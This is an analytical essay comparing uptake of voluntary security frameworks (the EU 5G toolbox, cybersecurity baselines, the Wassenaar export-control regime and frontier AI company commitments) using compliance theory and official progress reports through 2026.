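# Why Voluntary Technology Security Frameworks Are Implemented Unevenly, and What That Predicts for AI

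## Voluntary security frameworks and how their uptake is measured

A voluntary security framework is a set of measures that governments or companies agree or are urged to follow, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. Lawyers call these frameworks "soft law", as opposed to "hard law", which a court or regulator can enforce. Governments have used them for decades to control exports of sensitive technology, and more recently to secure mobile phone networks and improve basic computer security. Since 2023, a good part of the world's AI policy has also relied on them.

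The parties to these frameworks rarely follow them to the same degree. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways a company can fall short. It may stay out, claim to take part without doing what the government recommended, do only some of it, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. A public promise may also make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The list applies almost as well to states. There is now a fairly long record of who followed through on frameworks for mobile networks, cybersecurity and exports, but the record for AI is short.

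A framework can be voluntary for the party that adopts it but binding on those who must carry it out. No EU body can force a member state to restrict a supplier of network equipment, but once the state passes a law doing so, its phone companies have to obey it. Some voluntary frameworks also carry more weight than a recommendation. In the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the secretariat of one export-control group describes its members' decisions as "politically binding". A government that breaks such a decision risks its standing with the other members, but it cannot be taken to court.

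### Why governments choose them over law

The clearest figures on why governments choose voluntary frameworks concern speed. The European Parliament and the EU's heads of government raised concerns about the security of 5G mobile networks in March 2019, and the EU issued non-binding measures in January 2020. The European Court of Auditors' *5G roll–out in the EU* (2022) compares this with two binding laws in related fields. The directive on network and information security took more than three years from proposal to adoption and the telecoms code more than two, and member states then needed further time to write them into national law. Operators signed most of their 5G equipment contracts in 2020 and 2021, so a law on that timetable would have arrived after those purchases. According to the operators' trade association, some operators had already chosen their suppliers by the time the non-binding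 measures came out.

Governments also want to keep control of national security. The EU treaties leave it to the member states, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, treated 5G suppliers as a national security question. Under that interpretation, the Commission could recommend and coordinate measures but not impose them. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that 5G equipment could also be treated as a single-market product, on which the EU may legislate. The EU had already adopted its directive on network and information security on that basis, so relying on non-binding measures for 5G was more a choice than a legal necessity. Governments have kept similar control over exports. Under the founding text in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), the decision to allow or refuse an export is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

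A text without penalties is also easier to agree on. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides everything by consensus, and its founders included both Russia and the United States. When they first met in April 1996, they could not settle all the issues and suspended the meeting until July. The text they then accepted does not oblige members to refuse a sale just because another member has refused a similar one. It seems unlikely that all 33 founding states would have accepted a much stricter version, though this can't be tested.

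With AI, the usual argument for voluntary commitments is that the technology is uncertain. The companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 reserved the right to change their approach "given the evolving state of the science", provided that they publish the change and their reasons. The quotation is from *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Wang and colleagues see a related advantage in letting companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and pursue aims other than keeping their legal risk low. They also say that measures requiring many firms to act together, such as reorganising a supply chain, may be less likely to succeed if each firm is free to decline.

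Governments sometimes intend a voluntary framework to be temporary. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states that the companies intend to keep their commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues comes into force. When more companies joined that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Wassenaar, by contrast, has relied on national discretion since 1996. This difference may affect behaviour, because one standard explanation for compliance is the threat of regulation, meaning the expectation that binding law will follow if voluntary measures fail.

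### The four cases

The 5G toolbox is a list of non-binding measures for securing 5G networks. EU member states agreed on it in January 2020 in the NIS Cooperation Group, a committee of their representatives, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under the toolbox, governments should first give their authorities the power to restrict equipment on security grounds, and then restrict high-risk suppliers, meaning equipment makers open to interference by a foreign state. In the EU debate these are mainly the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. Mobile operators then have to comply, and they bear most of the cost, including the cost of replacing equipment already in use. EU rules on state aid limit how far governments can compensate them. The same committee monitors progress, relying on governments' reports about themselves. The Commission asked it for a first progress report by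 the end of June 2020, but has no power to enforce the measures.

A cybersecurity baseline is a short list of minimum security practices that a government encourages organisations to meet, such as installing software updates promptly and limiting who holds administrator rights. Two well-known examples are the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which dates from 2014, and the Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency first published in 2022. A public agency draws up the list without negotiating it with the organisations, and each company, hospital or local council decides whether to adopt it, then does the work and pays for it. The US goals have no certificate. To get a Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm fills in a questionnaire for an outside assessor to review or, for the higher grade, has the assessor test its systems.

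An export-control regime is a group of states that agree on lists of sensitive goods, while each state licenses exports under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, one of five such regimes, covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Its 42 member governments agree on the lists together. Each government then has to write them into national law and run a licensing system, and its exporters have to apply for licences and give up any sales that officials refuse. The regime has no inspectorate. Members report to one another every six months on arms transfers and on certain dual-use exports they have allowed or refused, according to the regime's website. If a member approves a sale of the most sensitive dual-use goods, and another member refused essentially the same sale in the past three years, it has to tell the rest within 60 days. Members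 keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders can check very little.

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made several overlapping sets of promises. Seven signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Sixteen signed a set of commitments in Seoul, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted 20 signatories. Six signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. In every case the company itself carries out the commitments and pays for them, and the arrangements for checking remain limited. Fortune (2023) reported that the 2023 commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology. In Seoul the companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying, testing for and limiting severe risks, and to explain how,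 "if at all", outsiders take part in the process. Under the 2026 accord each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. But the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

### Four levels of uptake

Uptake means how far a party has followed a framework. The everyday question of whether a country or company "complies" combines four separate facts. Endorsement means that the party has signed the framework or publicly agreed to it. Adoption means that it has put the framework into a law, a legal power or a published policy of its own. Implementation means that it has also used that power or carried out that policy. Effect means that the security risk has fallen as a result.

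| Level | 5G toolbox | Cybersecurity baseline | Export-control regime | Frontier AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A government agrees to the toolbox | A firm announces that it will meet the baseline | A government agrees to a new entry on the list | A company signs |
| Adoption | Parliament gives a minister power to restrict suppliers | The firm writes the practices into its security policy | The entry becomes national law | The company publishes a safety framework |
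| Implementation | The minister restricts a supplier and operators comply | Staff install the updates and remove old accounts | Officials review licence applications and stop risky sales | Staff run the tests and apply the safeguards |
| Effect | A foreign state has less chance to spy on or disrupt the network | Fewer attacks succeed | Fewer sensitive goods reach dangerous users | Severe harm from the models becomes less likely |

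In an invented EU country, Norland, two of the three mobile operators buy their antennas from a high-risk supplier. The government agrees to the toolbox in January 2020, and in 2021 parliament passes a law that lets the interior minister ban equipment that threatens national security. A researcher who counts laws would then class Norland as compliant. The minister issues no order, though, and the two operators keep buying from the supplier for three more years, so Norland has adopted the toolbox without implementing any of it. In 2024 a new minister bans the supplier, but only from the network core, the central part that routes traffic and manages subscribers. A researcher who counts restrictions would then class Norland as compliant too. But all three operators had always bought their core equipment elsewhere, so the ban prevents future purchases without removing any equipment. The supplier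 still sends software updates to thousands of antennas, and the risk is about the same as in 2020.

A neighbouring country may also face little risk without having passed any law, if its operators never bought from the supplier because a rival offered a better price. In that case, the toolbox did not reduce the risk. Similarly, many companies would have tested their products or protected their secrets without making a commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, so that readers can judge whether making it changed anything.

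Each level is harder to observe than the one before. Parties usually announce their endorsements, and anyone can look up a law, but a law may reveal little about what a government intends to do with it. The European Court of Auditors found that national laws on 5G security left open how to treat high-risk suppliers, and that the concrete decisions would probably come in secondary rules or in unpublished administrative and commercial decisions. Company practice is also hard to observe. The White House commitments gave no clear test of fulfilment, so Wang and colleagues broke them down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored companies only on what they had published. A company that acted but didn't disclose it therefore receives a zero, just like one that did nothing. Some silence is reasonable, since a detailed description of how a firm guards its model weights, the learned numbers that make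 up an AI model, may help thieves. Effect is the hardest level to measure, because it requires an estimate of the attacks and accidents that were prevented.

A yes-or-no count can be misleading even when it measures uptake at the right level. A ban that covers only the network's core and one that covers the whole network both count as restrictions, but they differ greatly in cost and protection.

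### States and companies as units of study

Researchers can compare states, such as the 27 members of the EU or the 42 in Wassenaar, to see how those that followed through differ from the rest, for instance in their alliances or the size of their installed base. For baselines and AI commitments, they can compare companies and other organisations by size, business model or customers. A pattern found among states may not hold among organisations.

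Part of the reason is that a government restricting a supplier passes most of the cost to phone companies, while an AI company that delays a product to finish a safety test bears the loss itself. If cost turned out to matter little to governments, that might only be because phone companies paid most of it.

The comparison is further complicated because operators may remove equipment under the toolbox only when national law requires it. Full removal in a country is then evidence about its government, and very little evidence about why companies keep promises they could safely break. Inferring company behavior from country results in this way is an example of the ecological fallacy, since a relation that holds between groups need not hold between their members.

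States and companies also differ in how firmly they can commit themselves. A parliament can turn a promise into a statute that stays in force until a later parliament repeals it. A company can write a policy, but the managers who wrote it can usually rewrite it, and the Seoul text expressly allows changes. But governments can legislate if they are dissatisfied with what companies do, while states mostly have no such authority above them. EU members come closest, because the Commission can propose a binding law, though their own ministers help decide whether it passes.

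AI companies choose whether to sign, so a study of signers alone leaves out the firms that stayed away, whatever their reasons. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 and again in Seoul, but are not among the six signers of the 2026 accord. A comparison among EU member states avoids this problem because all of them, reluctant or keen, took part in agreeing the toolbox. The AI samples are also small. With six companies, or even 20, one firm's change of course can shift the average, and only large differences will be distinguishable from chance.

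Cybersecurity baselines seem the closest match to the AI case, because in both the organisation that decides whether to adopt a measure also implements it and pays for it. But unlike an AI developer, a dental practice that delays its software updates is not racing a handful of rivals, and governments are unlikely to notice the delay.

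## Theory: why some parties carry out rules that nobody enforces

Much of the theory about unenforced rules comes from the study of treaties. Unlike a voluntary framework, a treaty is legally binding, but a court or police force can rarely make a state obey it. A government that breaks a treaty and one that ignores the 5G toolbox may face much the same consequences, such as complaints, embarrassment and some loss of trust. Scholars disagree about why states comply anyway, and about how much their compliance means.

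### Missing capacity and unclear rules

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They think neither this assumption nor the opposite one, that states keep promises only when it suits them, can be tested. For example, they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give several reasons to find their assumption plausible. Officials have little time to recalculate costs and benefits, so they follow the existing rule by default, and anyone who proposes to break it has to win an argument first. States also negotiate treaties to fit their interests and need not sign those that don't. And governments would be unlikely to spend years on a treaty's wording if they felt no duty to obey it.

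On this view, most failures to comply have causes other than a decision to cheat, such as ambiguous rules. GATT, the postwar trade agreement, prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection, US trade lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". It was debatable whether this broke the agreement.

Another cause is a lack of capacity. A government can stop its own nuclear tests, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions it has to change how power companies and drivers behave, which takes laws, technical staff and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covers. Most of those that hadn't were developing countries, and an expert group concluded that they generally couldn't report without technical help. Rich states also have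 trouble controlling private firms. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had some of the strongest export controls. Governments face a similar problem with the 5G toolbox, since they have to carry it out through phone companies.

Large economic changes also take years, so a count at any one moment may make a slow party look unwilling. Chayes and Chayes also think a regime needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. American police, for example, tolerate driving about ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways. The same happens even in arms control. The treaty on missile defences allowed certain radars only on the edge of the country, but the United States stayed in it while the Soviet Union built one some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government eventually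 admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

If this account is right, uptake should be lowest where staff and money are short or the rules are vaguely worded, and it should rise with time and outside help. But almost any failure can be blamed on limited capacity afterwards, so a fair test needs a measure of capacity, such as a regulator's budget or staff, taken before the outcome is known.

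### Agreements that ask little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states generally comply with treaties, but they doubt that this shows enforcement is unimportant. States choose what to attempt, and they seldom negotiate agreements that they expect to break constantly. In the paper's analogy, a school district cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, and its orchestras make about as many mistakes in concerts as those in a district that made no cuts. This does not show that rehearsals are a waste of money, because the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces.

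An agreement's "depth", the counterpart of musical difficulty, is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model two states that set tariffs on each other's goods. Each gains if the other cuts its tariffs, but each is tempted to keep its own high. If one cheats, the other can retaliate by raising its tariffs for a number of periods. The agreement holds only if the cheater would lose at least as much from this punishment as it gains by cheating.

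In their numerical example, tariffs start at 100 percent and each state values the next period at 95 percent of the present one. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if the states threaten two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer threats, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. So a high rate of compliance with little enforcement may simply mean that states have avoided deeper agreements.

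The historical evidence for this is fairly good but mixed. An early US–Soviet arms agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and most cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade rules did become stricter over time, and members also strengthened enforcement. Under GATT, either side in a dispute could veto a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. Under its successor, the World Trade Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless all members agree to stop it. However, a later arms treaty cut strategic warheads by 40 percent with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing at the time, so the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seem. That may be true, but it is an after-the-fact explanation, and the capacity account is prone to those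 too.

They are more convincing about deliberate violations. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships between the world wars, yet the Japanese battleship Yamato was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced. A shortage of staff or unclear wording can't explain that. Still, they concede that technology, prices, domestic politics and new ideas have together done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. The cost of complying can fall for reasons unrelated to a framework, and compliance then rises without any change in the penalties.

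### Whether signing changes behaviour

Even a demanding agreement changes nothing if the only parties that sign it would have acted anyway. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) looks for this kind of selection in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule. States that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and other current transactions. The IMF neither directly rewards states for accepting nor punishes them for staying out. In data on up to 133 members each year from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in about 26 percent of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), while other states did so in about 76 percent (1,326 of 1,746).

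Signing may not have caused most of that 50-point gap. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before they signed. Even long before signing, these states restricted payments less often than states that never signed.

An ordinary regression can adjust for causes that researchers measure, such as economic growth, but not for a government's private commitment to open markets. To account for such unmeasured causes, von Stein used one equation for signing and separate equations for restrictions by signers and non-signers. The term μ represents unmeasured causes of signing, and ε represents unmeasured causes of restrictions. If the unmeasured causes that make a state more likely to sign also make it less likely to restrict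 payments, then Cov(ε, μ) < 0. An ordinary regression would then overstate the treaty's influence by including the effect of those causes.

The estimated correlation was −0.53 for signers, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. For non-signers it was −0.34, too imprecise to rule out zero. After the correction, signing made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year after lifting restrictions, and made almost no difference from the second year on. Selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the effect the ordinary method had found, depending on the year.

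von Stein concludes that the treaty works mainly as a screen, because joining takes enough effort to keep out states that don't intend to comply. This depends on the IMF acting as a gatekeeper. A framework that anyone can sign in an afternoon would screen out very few, and a signature on it would reveal less about later behaviour.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, published in the same issue, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply that an agreement can both screen parties and constrain them. A government that expects breaking a promise to damage its reputation will hesitate to make the promise, and the same concern will discourage it from reneging later. They add that good behaviour before signing may itself be an effect of the treaty, if governments are preparing for it.

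Simmons and Hopkins also raise serious statistical objections. One variable in von Stein's signing equation marks the years after a state has signed, so it predicts signing perfectly whenever it applies, and the method can't produce reliable estimates. When Simmons and Hopkins removed the correction for selection and changed nothing else, the estimated effect rose only from von Stein's 13 points to about 16. Simmons's original study had reported as much as 27. Most of the difference between von Stein's and Simmons's results therefore came from other modelling choices, especially how each study allowed for the time since a country last restricted payments.

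They then compared signers directly with similar non-signers. For 66 countries that signed during the period, they looked for close matches among 1,634 six-year stretches in which a country had not signed. They matched on past restrictions and on signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the signers, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signers were 24.2 points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points. That interval includes von Stein's figure of 13, and matching can't remove differences that nobody measured. In a later review of compliance research, Simmons calls the available methods for handling selection "highly imperfect".

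Signing probably has some effect, but comparing signers with non-signers will usually exaggerate it. A record of what each party did before it signed is much more useful.

### Soft law as a deliberate choice

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes fully hard law as having precise wording, binding obligations, and a third party with the authority to interpret and apply them. Negotiators can soften any one of these and leave the others strong. The paper argues that they choose softer forms when those solve their problem better, for instance because the facts are uncertain or governments want to keep their freedom of action. A soft text is therefore not evidence of bad faith. A decade later, *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) reported that scholars had still reached no consensus on soft law.

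This theory explains the choice of form, so it bears only indirectly on uptake. Parties that chose a soft text because they were uncertain should tighten it as they learn more, while those that chose it to avoid burdensome action will probably leave it vague. The ozone agreements, as Chayes and Chayes describe them, fit the first pattern. In 1985 states agreed only to cooperate on research and policy, in 1987 they agreed to halve their consumption of certain chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by then. Downs and colleagues would point out, however, that much of the reduction was already under way.

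Soft rules may also interfere with hard ones. Shaffer and Pollack show in *Hard v. Soft Law* that the two often work against each other, and criticise earlier work for treating them almost entirely as alternatives or complements. For example, a government that dislikes a binding rule might promote a softer text that conflicts with it. Good compliance with the soft text could then undermine a law that would have done more.

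### A simple decision rule

The following rule is a simplified illustration that none of these authors proposed. A party carries out a measure when

**b + m + p·s ≥ c**

Here b is the security benefit to the party itself, m is any outside reward, such as a contract or the goodwill of an ally, and c is the cost. The probability of being caught is p, and s is the penalty, which can include lost reputation as well as a fine. The units are arbitrary.

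Suppose three parties face the same voluntary framework. Each has b = 4, a 0.5 chance of being caught and a penalty of 2, so p·s = 1. A law then raises the chance of being caught to 0.9 and the penalty to 6, so p·s = 5.4.

| Party | m | c | b + m + p·s, voluntary | Acts? | b + m + p·s, under the law | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 5 | Yes | 9.4 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 6 | 8 | Yes | 12.4 | Yes |
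| C | 0 | 9 | 5 | No | 9.4 | Yes |

Two of the three parties comply with the voluntary framework. A would have acted without it, since its own benefit of 4 exceeds its cost of 2. Whether the framework changed B's behaviour depends on the source of B's outside reward. If a customer would have paid for the security work anyway, B's total without the framework is 7, still above its cost of 6, and the framework has changed nobody's behaviour. If the customer pays only because the framework exists, B's total without it is 4, and B complies because of the framework. The compliance rate is two-thirds in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether the framework had any effect.

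Better detection alone isn't enough for C, because with p = 0.9 and the old penalty of 2, its total is 5.8, against a cost of 9. A higher penalty alone raises the total only to 7. The law works here because it raises both. A subsidy of 4 would also work, because it would cut C's cost to 5, which equals its voluntary total. Chayes and Chayes favour a remedy close to this, while Downs and colleagues would look first to the penalty. But if C has no qualified staff and can't hire any, neither a fine nor a modest subsidy will make it act.

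The rule also leaves out misunderstanding, since a party may sincerely believe it has already done what a vague text requires. The values of the rule's terms can change after signing. A party that signs when c is 4 may stop complying when c reaches 9, even if it never intended to deceive anyone.

### Tests on companies

Companies face an extra difficulty when the public judges a whole industry by its worst member. If one chemical plant explodes, people may distrust every chemical firm, so each firm gains from the others' safety work whether or not it does its own. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three resulting problems. Firms with poor records may be the most eager to join a programme ("adverse selection"), members may do less than they promised ("moral hazard"), and firms that don't join may benefit from the industry's better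 reputation without contributing ("free riding").

The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989, five years after the deadly chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, in response to the industry's bad public image. In a study published by the US National Academies, Nash finds that such codes have emerged in industries that the public and government see as inherently unsafe, lacking in self-control or untrustworthy. That suggests that firms join partly to protect themselves from outside pressure, and they may not have to follow the code to get that protection.

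In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the programme to test two opposing predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected it to make environmental improvement a normal part of members' operations. Critics expected some firms to exploit the scheme because it had no explicit penalties. The results favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful programme, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

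It is harder to say how much of this the programme caused. If firms with worse records were more likely to join, members could look bad next to non-members even if the programme had helped them a little. Lenox also told Duke University's student newspaper that chemical firms in general had become cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). A simple before-and-after comparison of members would therefore have made Responsible Care look more effective than it was.

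The programme also changed after the study. The Duke Chronicle quoted a reply in which the industry said it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The 2000 result therefore applies to an early version with weaker checks. King later argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and usually on impartial evaluation too. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he also cited a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. None of this proves that outside verification reduced pollution or made plants more secure.

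Oil shipping offers a clearer change in behaviour, though under binding rules. Downs and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, report that an international body limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea from 1954 to 1978, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, which keep it from mixing with oil. The tanks cost money and took up cargo space, yet almost every owner installed them. Port officials could easily check the equipment and could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The case shows that expensive measures can achieve nearly full compliance when checks are easy and the penalty is large, but because p and s rose together, it can't show which mattered more.

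*The Regulation Dilemma* (Potoski and Prakash, 2004) describes government incentives for businesses that monitor their own compliance with environmental law and promptly report and correct violations. Under the decision rule, these incentives usually work only if there is a real chance of detection. A firm that faces a 0.5 chance of being caught and a penalty of 2 expects to lose 1 by staying silent, so it gains from confessing if the reduced penalty is 0.5. If the chance of being caught falls to 0.1, the expected loss from silence is only 0.2, and the firm does better to say nothing. Promises of self-policing should therefore be more reliable where inspectors are active.

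### What each theory predicts

The theories overlap, and more than one can be right about the same party. They differ most clearly in their predictions about what happens when cost, capacity or penalties change.

| Explanation | Who should follow through | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity and clear rules | Parties with enough staff, money and time, especially where the text is precise | Well-resourced parties ignore clear measures for years |
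| Shallow commitments | Parties that have to change little; uptake falls as cost rises | Parties carry out costly measures with no reward or penalty |
| Selection | Parties that were already acting before they signed | Similar parties diverge only after one of them signs |
| Soft law as a deliberate choice | Parties that tighten the text as uncertainty falls | The text stays vague long after the facts are clear |
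| Outside rewards | Parties whose customers or allies care about the measure | Uptake is the same with and without such pressure |
| Enforcement or threat of regulation | Parties that expect checks and penalties | Uptake stays the same when the threat appears or disappears |

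## Official progress reports: the EU 5G toolbox from 2020 to 2026

The 5G toolbox is a fairly clean test of these predictions, because every member state agreed to the same text at the same time and official bodies have since checked progress several times. By 2023 most governments had given themselves the power to restrict high-risk suppliers, but only ten had used it. Officials have published much less about what operators then removed from their networks.

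### How the member states made the toolbox

The Commission issued a recommendation with a timetable in March 2019, four days after the EU's heads of government had called for a joint approach. Each member state first assessed the risks to its own networks and sent the results to the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, by July. The NIS Cooperation Group used the results to write a joint risk assessment, published in October, that set out the likely attackers, the most sensitive parts of a network and the main weaknesses. The group then drew up the toolbox and published it on 29 January 2020. The Commission endorsed it the same day and asked governments to take their first concrete steps by the end of April.

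In individual meetings with Commission officials in autumn 2020, governments called this process timely and proportionate and welcomed the freedom to adapt the measures to national circumstances, according to the European Commission's *Report on the impacts of the Commission Recommendation of 26 March 2019* (2020). States with few staff in this field found the deadlines hard. Some governments said the process had directly influenced mobile operators' security decisions. But they were judging their own work, and they had reason to like a text that left the main decisions to them.

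The toolbox contains strategic measures, technical measures and supporting actions. The strategic measures (SM01 onward) concern a government's power over what operators buy and from whom. The technical measures (TM01 onward) concern how operators run their networks, such as who can log in and how quickly staff install software updates. The Commission and ENISA do much of the work on the supporting actions, which include technical standards, security certificates, EU funding and the screening of foreign investment.

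In October 2020, EU heads of government called on member states to make full use of the toolbox, and in particular to restrict high-risk suppliers. Ministers repeated the call in December 2022 and warned that delay could make networks more vulnerable.

### Restricting a high-risk supplier

SM03, the measure on high-risk suppliers, requires several decisions. A government first needs a law that lets its authorities assess suppliers and restrict their equipment. The authorities then assess each supplier. The toolbox recommends criteria such as how easily a non-EU government could interfere with the supplier, whether the supplier can guarantee deliveries, and how good its products and security practices are. Close links to a foreign government count against a supplier, as does a home country whose laws lack democratic checks. Some states have added criteria, and a few require the supplier to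 be based in particular countries, such as members of the EU, NATO or the OECD.

Next, the authorities decide which parts of the network the restriction will cover. The joint risk assessment rated the network core and the software that manages it as critical, and the radio access network (the antennas and base stations that connect phones) as highly sensitive. The toolbox recommends restrictions on all of these. Finally, the government issues its decision and the operators carry it out, often after a transition period.

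National laws differ in the powers they grant and the time they give operators to comply. By 2023, 24 states had passed a law of this kind or were preparing one. Nineteen of them said they could order operators to remove equipment already in use, and 17 had or planned a way to block equipment before operators deploy it. Twelve had written transition periods into the law or draft, typically of two to seven years. The long periods make a ban much cheaper. The Commission assumes that operators replace 10 to 15 percent of their equipment each year anyway, so over seven years they would replace most of it without a ban, and the ban would mainly affect whom they buy from next.

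In the 2020 survey for the first progress report, 21 states rated the risk of foreign state interference through the 5G supply chain as high or very high, and none thought existing measures were highly effective against it. Three years later, fewer than half as many states had restricted a supplier. The published results don't show how each state answered, but concern about the risk was evidently not enough to make governments act.

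### What each official check counted

The first check came five months after the toolbox. For the NIS Cooperation Group's *Report on Member States' Progress in Implementing the EU Toolbox* (2020), 26 states filled in a standard template between mid-May and the end of June. The group then rated each measure's "maturity" on a seven-step scale from very low to very high, based on what states said they had done, when they planned to finish, and how complete their answers seemed. A state with a firm plan could therefore raise a measure's rating before it had done anything.

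This affected SM01, which gives regulators stronger general powers. The group rated it medium to high, although only six states had adopted the necessary measures. Fourteen more were working on them, and eight of those states were well advanced. Four had no clear plans or hadn't decided whether to act. The group called its method "ad hoc" and the levels indicative, and the levels are better read as a forecast than as a count of results.

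The European Court of Auditors made the second check, which covered the period to May 2021 with some later updates. Its staff interviewed authorities in Finland, Germany, Poland and Spain, along with operators and equipment makers, and surveyed the telecoms regulators of all 27 member states. They were further removed from the toolbox than the committee that had written it, but their main finding on uptake also combined two groups. They reported that a majority of states were restricting high-risk suppliers or were "in the process of applying" restrictions, which doesn't show how many states had restrictions in force.

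The auditors also listed uncertainty about how to handle security among the reasons some states were late in assigning radio spectrum to 5G operators. In those countries, indecision about suppliers may have delayed the networks themselves. The Commission did not have enough information on how governments would treat the costs if operators had to remove equipment without a transition period, which made it hard to judge which states faced the largest costs.

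The third check, the NIS Cooperation Group's *Second report on Member States’ Progress in implementing the EU Toolbox* (2023), is the most useful because it counts the states that have legal powers separately from those that have used them. All 27 states answered its questionnaire between June 2022 and May 2023. The table gives the number of states at each stage.

| Measure | Done | In progress or planned | No action |
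|---|---|---|---|
| SM01: stronger powers for regulators | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| SM02: audits of operators and duties to supply information | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| SM03: a law that allows restrictions on high-risk suppliers | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| SM03: restrictions actually in place | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| SM04: controls on outside firms that run or support networks | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| SM05: more than one supplier for each operator | 9 | 2 | 16 |
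| SM06: a balance of suppliers across the country | 3 | 6 | 18 |

All 27 member states had endorsed the toolbox, and 21 had adopted the legal half of SM03. Ten had used their powers, or 37 percent of all member states and just under half of those with a law. At least six of the ten restricted the radio access network as well as the core, and the other four kept the scope of their decisions confidential. The published evidence therefore confirms that six member states had done roughly what SM03 recommends.

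Even these restrictions took different forms. In three states, authorities ruled case by case on operators' applications to deploy equipment. One state had publicly excluded Huawei and ZTE from its 5G network. Another had warned operators of critical infrastructure that the two firms' equipment was a threat.

### Which measures moved first

Member states made the fastest progress on the measures that gave authorities more power. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of states that had completed SM01 rose from six to 23, and the number that had completed SM02 rose from seven to 18. Although the toolbox is voluntary, a binding law was responsible for part of this progress. The EU's telecoms code already required member states to update their rules on network security, and they carried out SM01 as part of that work or alongside it. In most cases, they implemented SM02 with the code too. By January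 2023, 25 states had told the Commission that they had fully written the code into national law. The toolbox may still have influenced the content of the new rules.

Progress was slowest on the measures that affect purchases. Sixteen states had taken no action to make each operator use several suppliers, and 18 had done nothing about the national balance of suppliers. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern. A government gives up little by passing a law it may never use, whereas a restriction costs operators money and may damage relations with China. A lack of capacity could produce a similar pattern, because few firms make 5G radio equipment and a workable diversity rule is difficult to write. Capacity is a weaker explanation for the gap within SM03, since a government that has already drafted a law and a list of criteria has done much of the technical work, and the remaining decision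 is largely political.

Some of the supporting actions were also delayed, not just the work of national governments. The EU planned a common security certificate for 5G equipment, but governments disagreed about whether certificates should take foreign interference into account. By the start of 2026 the scheme was years late and blocked.

### The count in 2026

There has been no third progress report in the same format. The best recent figures come from a March 2026 survey of the 27 member states, Norway, Switzerland and the UK by Cullen International, a research firm that follows telecoms regulation. Among EU members, Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary had no framework for high-risk suppliers, and Croatia had only proposed one. The other 23 member states had one in place, two more than in 2023.

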